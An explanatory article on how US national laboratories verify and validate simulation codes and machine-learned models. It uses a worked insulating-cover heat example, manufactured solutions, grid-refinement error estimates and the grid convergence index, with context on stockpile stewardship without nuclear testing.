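# Verification and validation of scientific computing and AI software at national laboratories

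## What verification and validation are, and why the laboratories need them

Verification means checking that software solves its stated equations correctly and accurately enough. Validation means judging, by comparison with independent measurements, whether a model is accurate enough for its intended use. Engineers in many fields do both, but the national laboratories of the US Department of Energy have unusually strong reasons to, because they use simulations to study questions that no full test can settle, such as whether an aging warhead would still work or how a reactor core would behave in a severe accident.

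### Judging weapons without exploding them

Three of the department's laboratories design nuclear weapons. According to a National Academies review from around 2013, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the "physics package", the parts that produce the nuclear explosion, while Sandia designs the non-nuclear components and fits the weapon to its missile or aircraft. Contractors run all three, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency within the department, oversees them.

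Weapon designers had computer codes from the early 1950s but did not have to rely on them heavily. They used the codes to work out a concept and spot trends, then exploded a device underground to see whether they were right. A 2000 article from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory said that efficiency had hardly mattered "as long as Mother Nature got to vote." The Advanced Simulation and Computing Program's *25 Years of Accomplishments* (2022), NNSA's history of its simulation work, reports that more than 1,000 underground tests over roughly 40 years let designers get by with fairly simple computation.

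The last American nuclear test, named Divider, took place on September 23, 1992. A moratorium followed, and then the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, which the United States has signed but not ratified. The U.S. Code, under *Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Matters*, requires a program to keep the stockpile "safe, secure, and reliable without the use of underground nuclear weapons testing."

At the time, no one knew whether this could be done. *Sandia's heritage in Advanced Simulation and Computing*, from Sandia Lab News, reports that Victor Reis, then the department's head of defense programs, told the first planning workshop in 1994 that the laboratories had about ten years to build good enough simulations. After that, he said, the country would need to test again and probably could not. In 1995 the department created the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative, now the Advanced Simulation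 and Computing (ASC) program, to improve the computers, the codes and the physical models inside the codes together. The first ten-year goal was a machine capable of 100 trillion calculations per second. El Capitan, the program's current flagship, peaks at 1.8 quintillion, or 18,000 times as many. In *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (2026), Williams, NNSA's administrator, asked Congress for $910 million for ASC in fiscal year 2027.

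The laboratories replaced nuclear testing with a combination of simulation, old test records, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and inspection of real weapons. They use all of these to assess the stockpile each year. Sandia Lab News' *Labs Director 'absolutely confident in the stockpile'* (2025) describes how Sandia makes its assessment. At least one weapon of each type goes through the Pantex Plant in Texas for examination and non-nuclear tests, and engineers use the results partly to validate their models. Three independent teams make their own assessments, and the director signs a letter that goes to the president and Congress. The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore and the commander of US Strategic Command also write letters.

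The arrangement is under some political strain. President Trump has threatened to resume testing "on an equal basis" with Russia and China, which Washington accuses of very low-yield tests. The Arms Control Association notes in *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that nobody has independently confirmed those accusations. ExchangeMonitor reported in *Wright* (2026) that Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in May that the country has no need to test, though the president could choose to. A change in what NNSA builds probably matters more for the simulations. Williams told Congress that the agency would no longer define itself only by scientific stewardship and would concentrate on producing weapons, including novel ones. In the past, a new warhead came with its own series of tests. The more a new design differs from those already tested, the more its assessment depends on extrapolation, which means using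 a model under conditions outside those in which it was trained, calibrated or validated.

Civilian users meet the same difficulty. Engineers can't melt down a full-size power reactor to check a safety code, an underground store for nuclear waste has to hold for thousands of years, far longer than any test could run, and climate models can be compared with only one Earth. In the Sandia report *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*, Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano (2007) propose a way to grade the evidence behind a simulation. They credit the big risk studies of reactors and waste storage with showing how many separate things have to go right before a computed result can survive hostile scrutiny.

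### From an equation to a number in a decision

Suppose a flat insulating cover, 2 centimeters thick, shields an electronic component from a ten-minute fire. The component fails if the inner face of the cover gets hotter than 120 °C. A model's intended use is the question or decision that its result has to inform, which here is whether the cover is thick enough. The quantity of interest is the specific output on which that decision depends, which here is the temperature of the inner face after ten minutes.

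Physics supplies an equation. Heat flows from hot to cold, faster where the temperature changes more steeply, and a thin layer warms up by whatever heat it takes in and does not pass on:

ρc ∂T/∂t = k ∂²T/∂x²

Here T is temperature, t is time, x is depth into the cover, k is the conductivity of the material, and ρc is the heat needed to warm a cubic meter of it by one degree. The fire delivers a steady flow of heat q to the outer face, and no heat leaves through the inner one. Using this equation assumes that other effects are small enough to ignore. A real cover has screws that carry heat past the insulation, and the material may char. If those effects matter, the equation is wrong for the purpose, and more computing power will not correct the error.

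Suppose the inputs are a k of 0.1 watts per meter per degree, a ρc of 400,000 joules per cubic meter per degree, a q of 2,000 watts per square meter, and a starting temperature of 20 °C. The exact solution gives an inner-face temperature of 105.3 °C, almost 15 degrees below the limit. If the conductivity is actually 10% higher, the temperature rises to 111 °C. If the fire is 20% stronger, it rises to 122 °C and the component fails.

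For most real shapes no exact solution exists, so a program has to approximate. Discretization replaces the continuous equation with a finite set of numbers on a grid or mesh. The program stores the temperature at points a distance Δx apart and moves forward in short time steps Δt, updating each interior point from its neighbors:

Tᵢ(new) = Tᵢ + (kΔt / ρcΔx²) (Tᵢ₊₁ − 2Tᵢ + Tᵢ₋₁)

With three points across the cover, and time steps too short to add noticeable error, this gives 99.9 °C. Five points give 103.8 °C and nine give 104.9 °C. The error falls from 5.4 degrees to 1.5 to 0.4, by a factor approaching four each time the spacing halves. It therefore shrinks roughly as the square of the spacing, and the exponent, two, is the method's order of accuracy.

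Whoever then writes the program has to remember that the grid point on the outer face represents only half a layer of material. If they give it the heat capacity of a whole layer, the program will run without an error message and produce smooth, believable temperatures that are a little too low.

The analyst then runs the code on a particular machine with particular libraries and input files. Oberkampf and colleagues stress human mistakes at this stage. An analysis may involve tens of geometry files, perhaps hundreds of materials and thousands of fasteners or welds, and even the most careful people will sometimes pick the wrong one. The result is 105 °C, and someone has to decide whether 15 degrees of margin is enough.

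The laboratories' codes do the same thing at a much larger scale. According to the National Academies review, a typical Livermore weapons code had 750,000 to a million lines, plus about three million lines of shared libraries. One calculation of X-rays moving through hot gas had more than 275 million unknowns and took 30,000 time steps to cover 12 billionths of a second. Laboratory staff also showed the reviewers that changing the parameters, the physical model or numerical choices such as the mesh significantly affected a simulated implosion. The parameters mattered least, although early uncertainty studies had concentrated on them. When staff replaced an older equation of state (the relation between a material's pressure, density and temperature) with a more modern one, the results got worse.

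### The basic terms

Verification has two parts. Code verification checks a program for mistakes in its algorithms or source code, using problems with known answers. Running the cover program on a plain slab and comparing the result with the exact 105.3 °C is a small example, and it would expose the half-layer mistake. Solution verification estimates the numerical error in a single calculation whose exact answer is unknown. An analyst would be doing this if they had only the results 99.9, 103.8 and 104.9 °C and had to estimate how far off the last one was.

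Neither shows whether the heat equation suits a charring cover with screws in it. Answering that takes experiments, so it belongs to validation. Specialists still confuse the two terms. The ASC program's history describes the Sedov problem, a spherical blast wave with an exact mathematical solution, as a common test for "model validation", although comparing a code with a formula can only verify it. Specialists also disagree about how much "validation" should cover. The definition used here includes the judgment that a model is accurate enough. Oberkampf and colleagues would use the word only for measuring the mismatch with experiments, and treat prediction under new conditions and the final judgment of adequacy as separate steps. They report that combining these steps regularly causes misunderstandings between the people who present results and the people who use them. Their concern seems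 justified, because a model can closely match every available experiment and still be unfit for a decision about conditions that nobody has measured.

Calibration is adjusting a model's inputs or parameters so that its output fits measurements. It is often unavoidable, but it can hide other errors. Suppose a laboratory heats a real cover and measures 105 °C, while the three-point calculation gave 99.9 °C because its grid was too coarse. The analyst leaves the grid alone and raises the conductivity, which was already correct, by 10%. The model now gives 105.1 °C, but only because the second error cancels the first. In a cover twice as thick, the errors no longer cancel, and the tuned model shows the inner face warming by nearly 10 degrees in ten minutes instead of the correct 5.

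Validation therefore needs measurements that were not used in calibration. According to the ASC program's history, material models in the 1990s relied on "fudge" factors fitted to particular experiments, which helped with trends but were "wholly inadequate" for conditions nobody had observed. The laboratories' later practice is to fix one configuration of a model and test it against a suite of experiments without retuning it for each. But code developers told the National Academies reviewers that for some key phenomena, including boost (the use of fusion reactions to increase the yield of a fission weapon), they could still predict well only after calibrating to experiments problem by problem.

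Uncertainty quantification means identifying the sources of uncertainty in a prediction and computing their combined effect. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) presents the goal as a range of values for the quantity of interest rather than a single number. Aleatory uncertainty comes from inherent variation. For example, some fires burn hotter than others, and studying more past fires will not reduce that variation. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. If the manufacturer has measured the conductivity of only three samples, the average for the whole production run is a fixed but poorly known number, and more measurements would improve the estimate. In practice the two kinds are often hard to separate, because a few samples also cannot show how much a material varies.

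Even a simple heat-flow problem leaves a lot of room for judgment. In *Formulation of the thermal problem*, Dowding, Pilch and Hills (2007) set other specialists a challenge much like the cover: one-dimensional heat flow through a solid, a set of experiments, and a regulatory limit on the probability that the surface gets too hot. The participants all used the same equation, which was about as simple as such equations get, but they described the material's uncertainty and used the experiments in different ways. Hills, Dowding and Swiler reported in *Thermal challenge problem* that the estimates of the probability of failure varied by a factor of ten.

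A program can be reproducible without being correct. The three-point program returns 99.9 °C on every run, which is more than five degrees wrong. Conversely, two computers can round numbers differently and disagree in the tenth digit while both are accurate enough for any decision about the cover. Repeatability is still useful because intermittent mistakes are hard to track down. Oberkampf and colleagues treat it as part of software quality, separate from the tests of whether the algorithms give the right answer.

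Credibility is how well the collected evidence supports using a model's result for its intended purpose. Detailed physics does not by itself make a result credible. Oberkampf and coauthors "flatly reject" the argument, which they had heard from colleagues, that a simulation with higher-fidelity physics must predict better.

### What changes when a model learns from data

The laboratories now use trained models alongside these codes, and sometimes inside them, to replace, correct or speed up simulations of physical systems. This is called scientific machine learning.

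The most established kind is the surrogate model, a fast approximation, often a neural network, trained to imitate a slow simulation. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues, 2023), the ASC program's plan for AI, puts the speedup at up to a thousandfold, with limited loss of accuracy. By 2025, the Department of Energy's *AI* described surrogates as already speeding up stockpile simulations. A learned component instead handles one part of an ordinary simulation. In the cover example, a network might supply the conductivity of charring material at each temperature while the usual solver computes the flow of heat.

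Foundation models are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. Ahrens and colleagues wanted to extend some of these models with classified weapons data to help engineers trace the causes of defects. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps by running tools and code. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* describes a group of agents that build, run, troubleshoot and tune supercomputer applications under human guidance. The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, a national program that connects AI with the laboratories' computers and experiments, is paying for many more AI projects.

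Unlike a simulation, which starts from equations, a trained model starts from data. The heat equation applies to a cover of any thickness, as long as its assumptions hold, so the analyst can simulate a different thickness by changing one input. A network trained on covers between 1 and 3 centimeters thick is a curve fitted to those examples. It will still return a temperature for a 6-centimeter cover, but nothing in an ordinary network ensures that the temperature is consistent with the conservation of heat. Adding grid points also reduces a simulation's error at a rate that can be predicted from theory, while analysts have no comparably dependable rule for adding training examples. In much earlier work, Oberkampf and colleagues used the term "fully empirical" for models that consist only of statistical fits to experiments, and advised against using them outside the range of their data.

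The distinction between codes built on physical laws and models fitted to data is not sharp. Weapons codes contain many fitted constants and tables, and researchers can build physical laws into a network or its training. Surrogates are harder still to classify, because their training data usually come from a simulation. A surrogate trained on three-point runs of the cover would learn to answer 99.9 °C, and it would score very well when tested against further three-point runs. The laboratories cannot easily avoid this dependence by training on measurements instead. Ahrens and colleagues estimate that a good model typically needs tens of thousands to millions of training samples, but full-scale weapons experiments are few and the underground test record is no longer growing, so simulations have to supply the rest. Until researchers settle how to establish trust in such models, the strategy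 from Ahrens and colleagues would restrict AI in high-consequence decisions to validated solutions or to work with a person in the loop.

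## Checking that a code solves its equations correctly

A single comparison with the exact answer may not expose the half-layer mistake in the insulating-cover program. On a fine grid of 129 points, the mistake lowers the computed temperature by only about 0.8 degrees. A correct program with five points computes a temperature 1.5 degrees too low, so the size of the error does not indicate a bug, and the programmer would probably blame the grid.

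A run on a second grid, with 65 points, reveals the mistake. The answer is about 1.6 degrees too low, so halving the spacing only halved the error, whereas a correct program would have cut it to a quarter.

### Measuring the rate

Testers describe the error with a simple model:

E ≈ C hᵖ

E is the difference between the computed and exact results, h is the grid spacing, p is the order of accuracy, and C is a constant that depends on the problem. Nobody usually knows C in advance, so a single error reveals nothing about p. Dividing the error on a coarse grid by the error on a finer one removes C and gives the observed order of accuracy:

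p = ln(E_coarse / E_fine) / ln(h_coarse / h_fine)

The tester compares this with the formal order, which follows from the algebra of the method. The usual way to approximate a second derivative combines a point with its two neighbors, and expanding the neighbors in a Taylor series gives

(uᵢ₋₁ − 2uᵢ + uᵢ₊₁) / h² = u″ + (h²/12) u⁗ + smaller terms

The leading error contains h², so the formal order is two.

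*Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* (Roy, 2004) ranks four ways of judging a code. An expert can decide whether the output seems right, or a tester can check that the error is small, that it shrinks as the grid gets finer, or that it shrinks at the expected rate. Roy recommends checking the rate because that test is the hardest to pass and therefore the most sensitive to mistakes.

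A correct code can fail the test if the grids are too coarse for the leading error to dominate, or if other numerical errors are too large. Two common sources of these other errors are iterative solutions that stop before they have fully converged and the rounding of numbers. Roy advises keeping both errors at least 100 times smaller than the discretization error.

The tester also needs an exact answer, because comparing grids only with one another, as in solution verification, can miss a coding mistake. If a programmer had typed in a conductivity 10% too high, the results would still converge at a second-order rate, but to the wrong temperature.

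### Starting from the answer

Complicated equations rarely have exact solutions, and the known ones tend to be too simple to test every term. For example, when a fluid fills the gap between two plates and one plate slides, the velocity varies linearly across the gap. Its second derivative is zero, which makes the viscous term zero, so a program could multiply that term by the wrong number and still pass. Roache (2019) reports in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification* that some early accuracy claims for commercial flow codes rested on such problems, which left whole terms of the equations untested.

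The method of manufactured solutions avoids the shortage of exact solutions by working backward. The tester substitutes a smooth function of their choice into the equation, which almost always leaves a remainder. Adding that remainder to the program as an artificial source term makes the chosen function the exact solution of the modified problem. The tester then runs the program on several grids and computes the observed order of accuracy.

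Roache demonstrates this on Burgers' equation, a simple stand-in for fluid flow:

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = α ∂²u/∂x²

If the tester chooses u = A + sin(x − Ct), where A and C are constants, the leftover is

Q = −C cos(x − Ct) + [A + sin(x − Ct)] cos(x − Ct) + α sin(x − Ct)

and the program has to solve the equation with Q added to the right-hand side. No real fluid need behave this way. That doesn't matter, because code verification concerns only the mathematics. Roy suggests sines and exponentials, chosen so that no derivative vanishes and no term swamps the others. The function also has to stay within limits that the code can handle, such as positive temperatures.

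### A worked example

Suppose a rod of length one has its ends held at zero temperature while a heat source f warms the inside. In suitable units, the steady temperature u satisfies −u″ = f. If we choose u = sin(πx), which is zero at both ends, differentiating twice gives f = π² sin(πx).

With h = 1/4 there are only three unknown temperatures, and the two outer ones are equal by symmetry. Call them a and the middle one b. The difference formula gives two equations:

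16(2a − b) = π² sin(π/4)

16(2b − 2a) = π²

The solution is a = 0.7446 and b = 1.0530. The exact midpoint value is 1, so the error is 0.0530. Halving the spacing reduces the error to 0.0130, and halving it again reduces the error to 0.0032. The observed orders are 2.03 and 2.01, so the program passes.

A deliberate bug now makes the program sample the heat source half a cell too far to the right, using f(x + h/2) instead of f(x).

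| Spacing | Correct program, midpoint error | Buggy program, midpoint error | Buggy program, largest error on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.0530 | 0.0271 | 0.1026 |
| 1/8 | 0.0130 | 0.0065 | 0.0455 |
| 1/16 | 0.0032 | 0.0016 | 0.0215 |
| Observed order from the last two grids | 2.01 | 2.01 | 1.08 |

Over the whole grid, the buggy program's order falls toward one, reaching 1.02 after another halving. The correct program's largest error is at the midpoint, so its order is two both there and over the whole grid. A tester who looked only at the midpoint would miss the bug, because the shift adds heat to the left half of the rod and removes it from the right half, and the two effects cancel at the exact center. The remaining error there is second-order and half the size of the correct program's, so the tester might even mistake the bug for an improvement.

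Something similar can happen in a real code. *Code-Verification Techniques for Particle-in-Cell Simulations with Direct Simulation Monte Carlo Collisions* (Freno, McDoniel and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Sandia on simulations that represent a plasma as many moving, colliding particles. The researchers planted two mistakes in the collision routine, one at a time. The first, a wrong sign in the average velocity of a colliding pair, stopped the particles' positions and velocities from converging, but the distribution of scattering angles still converged normally. The second made colliding particles swap velocities half the time and do nothing the other half. This left the average change in velocity correct, so positions and velocities converged as they should, and only the scattering angles revealed the mistake.

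These tests required a lot of computation because random noise had to shrink along with the grid error. The grid spacing fell by only a factor of three from the coarsest grid to the finest, but the number of particles rose from about 10,000 to 22 million.

### How many mistakes the method catches

In a blind test at Sandia, published in 2000, Knupp planted mistakes in a flow code that Salari had written and already verified. Salari then tested it with manufactured solutions. According to Roache, there were 21 cases, including one in which Knupp had changed nothing. The method caught all ten mistakes that affected accuracy, along with several less serious ones. As theory predicted, it missed several formal mistakes that did not alter the order of convergence.

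Sandia National Laboratories (2000) summarized the study as giving "a high degree of confidence" that the procedure finds every mistake that keeps a code from solving its equations correctly. The result is impressive, but that conclusion seems a little strong, because the study used only one code, one person chose the mistakes, and the tester knew the code intimately. A method that missed a quarter of such mistakes would still catch ten out of ten about 6% of the time.

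The method of manufactured solutions finds errors in ordinary use. Roache describes a radiation code in which it exposed mistakes in the input routines and the treatment of boundaries. According to the documentation for Nalu, a flow code, verification quite often reveals problems in the algorithm that would otherwise stay unknown. Researchers have also begun to apply the method to code meant for training language models. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) describes an audit of a collection of solver programs by manufactured solutions and grid refinement, in which a program for flow through porous material showed an observed order of accuracy of 2.00. The audit covered conventional solvers, not trained networks, which have no formal order to compare with the observed one.

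Roache cites an experienced reviewer, Rider, who objects that the source terms for manufactured solutions are difficult to produce and prone to error. These terms can fill pages for a realistic set of equations, so testers generate them with symbolic algebra software. In one case the software wrote constants with too few digits, which corrupted the test. Roache, who helped develop the method, accepts that it is a burden but argues that one general solution can replace about ten simplified ones.

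### What a passed test leaves open

A program can pass a manufactured-solutions test with a perfect second-order convergence rate even if its model omits the screws in the cover. According to the description of *spectroxide* (2026), a code for studying the afterglow of the Big Bang, manufactured solutions check the equations as coded, "not the physical correctness of the operator itself." They also don't show whether a program is slow or tends to crash, as long as its answers are right.

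The result also covers only the options the tester switched on. *Verification of Euler/Navier-Stokes codes using the method of manufactured solutions* (2004) reports second-order behavior in two flow codes, Premo and Wind, but expresses confidence only in "the options exercised." A code with 20 independent on-off settings has more than a million combinations, too many to run a refinement study for each. Roache advises users not to assume that a commercial, open-source or government code is verified, and to scrutinize any published results for the options they need.

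Code is harder to verify when the solution contains a shock, because the error model assumes a smooth solution. Across a sudden jump, a nominally second-order method usually falls to first order, so an observed order of one could come from the jump or from a bug. Freno, Matula and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Code-Verification Techniques for an Arbitrary-Depth Electromagnetic Slot Model*, where a wire lies on a metal surface. They removed the jump from the test problem so that they could check the rest of the code at second order.

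Another approach is to test the shock routine separately, on a problem with a known shock. This saves a lot of work but assumes that the routine behaves the same way when the rest of the code is running. Roy called jumps an open research issue in 2004. Roache describes several methods that researchers have developed since, including some that build the jump into the manufactured solution. Testing codes on jumps is probably the most serious of the gaps for weapons codes, which have to follow strong shocks.

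### Everyday testing

A passed order-of-accuracy test soon goes out of date because programmers keep changing their codes. Roache compares code verification to proving a theorem, which ends when the proof is complete. The comparison holds only for one version of a code with one set of options, and even then test runs do not formally prove that the code is correct.

Laboratories supplement the order test with ordinary software checks. A unit test runs one small routine on inputs with a known result and catches a wrong formula in the routine that contains it. Gopalakrishnan, Hovland and colleagues (2017), in *Report of the HPC Correctness Summit*, found such tests less common in older supercomputer codes because scientists find it hard to justify the effort of writing them. Automatic tools can catch other errors, such as using a variable before setting it or reading past the end of an array.

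A regression test compares a code's current output with an earlier version's to catch unintended changes. It doesn't check whether the earlier output was right. If the half-layer mistake was there when the programmer saved the reference result, the test will pass until someone fixes the mistake, and then it will fail. Version control keeps every past version of the code, so once a bug is detected, programmers can find the change that introduced it. Nightly builds, which compile and test the whole code automatically, narrow that search to one day's changes.

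*Verification Testing for Sierra Mechanics* (Carnes, 2013) describes how Sandia combined these practices for its Sierra family of engineering codes. Staff had rarely run the verification tests, perhaps only before a big release, but then began running them nightly on a large cluster, where a test could take two or three hours. Because harmless changes to a code often shift its results slightly and make ordinary regression tests fail, Sandia counted a verification test as passed, where possible, if the observed order was close enough to the expected one.

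Someone still has to decide how close a code's result must be to the expected answer. In *Mutant Accuracy Testing for Assessing the Implementation of Numerical Algorithms*, Wu and Mitchell complain that testers of numerical software generally rely on "fuzzily defined thresholds."

Sandia also built a tool that compares a user's input file with the test suite and marks the features and pairs of features that no test covers. Carnes's goal is to test the most critical features, since testing all of the code is unrealistic.

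Laboratories also compare codes with one another. If two codes disagree by more than their numerical errors, at least one is wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that they are correct, because programmers often base a new code on an older one, and both may contain the same mistake. Carnes excludes code comparison from Sierra's verification tests, and Roy advises caution. Comparing codes still seems worth doing where no exact solution exists, mainly to find disagreements.

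### Bugs that got through

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues wrote their report after a meeting that the Department of Energy sponsored in January 2017. They describe four bugs in some detail:

- Programmers working on NWChem, a chemistry code, undid an old optimization so that they could redo it better. The results came out wrong, and it took months to discover that an intermediate step needed an extra coefficient.
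- PF3D, which simulates lasers passing through plasma, froze when a scientist ran it as 524,288 parallel processes on Livermore's Sequoia computer. It would not freeze at smaller scales. The scientist spent months adding print statements before a specialized tool traced the fault to two overlapping stretches of communication code.
- ddcMD, which simulates the motion of molecules, froze now and then at large scale because one process could intercept a message meant for another. This happened only when the code wrote a small set of data immediately after a large one, and it took many hours of work to find.
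- A team moved part of a program onto a different type of processor. The two types rounded the same division differently, so one side sent 63 messages while the other tried to receive 62. The program stopped, and the team needed days to find out why.

These are anecdotes, presented to argue for more research on correctness. They describe working time lost to bugs, without a total or a rate, and they can't include bugs that nobody noticed. Only the NWChem bug produced wrong numbers. The other three made programs stop, which wastes time but is obvious. An order test on a few small grids would almost certainly have missed those three, because they depended on scale, timing or a mixture of processors.

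Full-scale testing would be the natural remedy, but Gopalakrishnan and colleagues consider frequent full-scale tests of every application practically impossible because many users share the largest machines. Developers mostly test with few processes and small inputs and expect the same behavior at full size, but according to the report, the behavior often differs.

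## Estimating the numerical error in a single calculation

Even a program without bugs gives an inexact answer on a finite grid. A real problem has no manufactured solution to compare with, so the analyst has to estimate the error from the computed results.

### Extrapolating from three grids

The usual method is Richardson extrapolation. Roy notes that Lewis Fry Richardson used it in 1910 to improve hand calculations of the stresses in a masonry dam.

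Suppose an analyst computes the same quantity on a fine, a medium and a coarse grid, with spacings h, rh and r²h. Call the results f₁, f₂ and f₃, and the unknown exact answer F. If the error is a constant C times the spacing to the power p, as in code verification, then

f₁ = F + Chᵖ

f₂ = F + C(rh)ᵖ

f₃ = F + C(r²h)ᵖ

The three unknowns are F, C and p. Subtracting neighboring results removes F:

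f₂ − f₁ = Chᵖ(rᵖ − 1)

f₃ − f₂ = Chᵖrᵖ(rᵖ − 1)

Dividing the lower line by the upper one leaves only rᵖ, and taking logarithms gives the observed order:

p = ln[(f₃ − f₂) / (f₂ − f₁)] / ln r

The error on the fine grid, Chᵖ, is then (f₂ − f₁)/(rᵖ − 1), and subtracting it from f₁ gives an estimate of the exact answer:

F ≈ f₁ − (f₂ − f₁)/(rᵖ − 1)

For example, suppose the grid spacing halves each time and the results are 10.40, 10.10 and 10.025. The differences are 0.30 and 0.075, their ratio is 4, and the observed order is 2. The estimated error on the finest grid is 0.075/3, or 0.025, so the extrapolated value is 10.000.

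Fitting three unknowns to three numbers leaves no data to test the fit. The analyst can check it by comparing p with the method's formal order, or by running the calculation on a fourth grid, which should give about 10.006 in this case.

Some researchers report only the relative difference between two grids, which can be very misleading. Roy gives the example of a 5% difference. With a third-order method and a halved spacing, it implies an error of about 0.7%. With a first-order method and a spacing reduced by a factor of 1.5, it implies about 9%. In 1994 Roache proposed the grid convergence index (GCI) to put such reports on a common footing:

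GCI = Fₛ |f₂ − f₁| / [|f₁| (rᵖ − 1)]

Fₛ is a safety factor. The true answer is about as likely to lie beyond the extrapolated value as short of it, so a band with a factor of 1 would contain it only about half the time. Roache recommends 1.25 when three grids give an observed order that matches the formal one, and 3 when the analyst has only two grids and must assume the order. In the example, 1.25 × 0.075 / (10.025 × 3) is about 0.31%, so the analyst can report 10.025 ± 0.031. With only the two finer grids, the index would be 0.75%.

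The same method applies to the insulating cover from the first section. To one more digit, the computed temperatures were 99.92, 103.79 and 104.94 °C. The observed order is 1.75, a little low because the coarsest grid has only three points, and the extrapolated temperature is 105.4 °C. The estimated error on the finest grid is 0.5 degrees, with a band of 0.6, and the actual error is 0.4. The band should be given in degrees because a percentage of a Celsius temperature depends on where zero is set. The grid error is therefore very small compared with the cover's 15-degree margin.

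A factor of 1.25 has a reasonable record in fluid flow. Roy cites two studies in which the index worked well. One used at least sixteen grids per case and found good results on its finer grids, and the other ran five test cases on four to seven grids each. But Xing and Stern, in *Factors of Safety for Richardson Extrapolation*, argue that there is too little statistical evidence to treat the band as a 95% confidence interval. It is probably best to treat the index as a useful convention.

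### Results that do not settle

This analysis works only in the asymptotic range, where the grids are fine enough for the leading error term to dominate. Suppose the fine grid in the example had given 10.25. The sequence 10.40, 10.10, 10.25 falls and then rises, so the ratio of the differences is −2, which has no real logarithm. The analyst therefore cannot compute the observed order, or the extrapolated value and index that depend on it. *Calculation Verification*, a Los Alamos report by Smitherman, Kamm and Brock (2005), lists such oscillation as a basic limitation of the standard analysis.

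If the fine grid had given 9.75, the differences between successive results would be growing. The formulas would then give an order of −0.2 and an "exact" answer of 12.2, which is higher than all three results even though they fall as the grid is refined.

A sequence that converges too quickly is also suspect. The results 10.40, 10.10 and 10.099 imply an order above 8, which is implausible for a second-order method, and an index of 0.00004%. Xing and Stern list this as another flaw in the index, because the uncertainty becomes unreasonably small when the observed order exceeds the theoretical one. Using the formal order instead makes the band a hundred times wider, but still only 0.004%. The last two results may agree by accident, and the analyst needs another grid to check.

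In any of these cases, the analyst may report the three results, describe the grids, and say that the numerical error is unknown. They must not quote an extrapolated value or an index, or present the spread as an error bound. They also should not drop the grid that does not fit and analyze the other two with an assumed order. Roy warns that outside the asymptotic range no safety factor is sure to be large enough. If the limit for the decision were 50, a result near 10 might still be usable, but that is an engineering judgment and the analyst should label it as one.

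Convergence can also fail in just one part of a solution. Roy describes a calculation of heating along a sharp cone at eight times the speed of sound, on grids of 40 × 40, 80 × 80 and 160 × 160 cells. The estimated error in the smooth part of the flow was as high as 8% on the coarsest grid and about 0.5% on the finest. The errors shrank at the second-order rate except at the point where the analysts had set the model to switch abruptly from smooth to turbulent flow.

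### Time steps, solvers and random samples

Time steps add their own error, which analysts estimate by shortening the steps while keeping the grid fixed. With nine points, the cover program gives 104.71 °C using 10-second steps and 104.82 °C using 5-second steps. The method is first-order in time, so halving the step halves the error, and the error remaining with 5-second steps is about as large as the change, 0.11 °C. An analyst who refines only the grid leaves the time-step error in every result and extrapolates to the wrong value.

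Many codes also solve millions of linked equations at each step. They start from a guess and improve it repeatedly, and stopping early leaves an iterative error. Analysts often stop when successive answers barely change, which is risky when the solver converges slowly. If each pass removes 1% of the remaining error, a difference of 0.001 between successive answers means the error is still about 0.1, which is more than the 0.075 difference between the two finer grids in the earlier example.

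Roy recommends watching the residual, which is the amount by which the current answer fails to satisfy the discretized equations. In the flow problems that Roy and colleagues studied, the residual closely tracked the true iterative error as both fell. Analysts can also estimate this error from the answers at three stages of the iteration, if those answers approach the limit steadily from one side. Rounding adds another error, which is usually much smaller.

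Codes that simulate particles by random sampling also have sampling error. Its typical size is the standard deviation of one sample divided by the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples. Rare events need especially many samples for a small relative error. If 10,000 simulated cases produce 10 failures, the estimated failure probability is 0.1%, with a standard error about a third as large.

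Extrapolation amplifies such noise. If two of the earlier results shift by only 0.02, giving 10.40, 10.12 and 10.005, the observed order drops from 2 to 1.3 and the extrapolated value moves from 10.000 to 9.925. Radtke, Martin and colleagues deal with this in *Robust verification of stochastic simulation codes* by fitting an error model many times to results at many levels of refinement. Their method gives an uncertainty for both the converged answer and the order of convergence, and also works for codes without random sampling.

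### Tracing the error in one output

Adjoint methods estimate the error in a particular quantity of interest, and can do so from one grid. Write the equations as Au = b, where u holds the unknown temperatures, and let the quantity of interest be a weighted sum of them, gᵀu. An approximate solution ũ leaves a residual R = b − Aũ. The analyst then solves a second problem, the adjoint:

Aᵀψ = g

The error in the quantity of interest follows in one line:

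gᵀ(u − ũ) = ψᵀA(u − ũ) = ψᵀR

Each entry of ψ gives the effect of a local error on the answer. For example, if the quantity of interest is the temperature at the midpoint of a heated rod with both ends held at zero, heat missing at the midpoint changes the answer twice as much as the same amount missing halfway toward one end. To estimate discretization error, the analyst computes the residual using the original equations or a finer grid, because a fully converged solution has a residual of nearly zero on its own grid.

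The adjoint method requires one extra linear solve for each quantity of interest. For a simulation that changes over time, the adjoint also runs backward from the end, so the computer has to store or recompute the whole history. Developers also have to write and verify the adjoint code. But the analyst learns where the error comes from and can refine the grid there. *Verification using Duality*, a presentation from Stanford, shows such a refinement for the lift on a body in a flow, and notes that the refined regions can be unorthodox. According to Roy, estimators of this general type work well on smooth, linear problems with simple geometry and become less reliable with strong nonlinearity or jumps.

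### When only one grid is affordable

Refinement studies take a lot of computing, and the largest simulations often already use the finest grid that the computer can handle. Lockard (2010), of NASA, notes that for a time-dependent three-dimensional problem, the work grows as the fourth power of the refinement factor. Halving the spacing takes 16 times as much computing, and halving it twice takes 256 times. Staten and Carnes, in *Affordable Solution Verification Enabled by Incremental Hex Mesh Scaling*, estimate that a study with even three uniformly refined meshes takes more than 100 times as much computing as the basic run. Lockard also cites a finding that errors may have to fall to about 0.1% before the expected order appears, a level that most flow simulations rarely reach.

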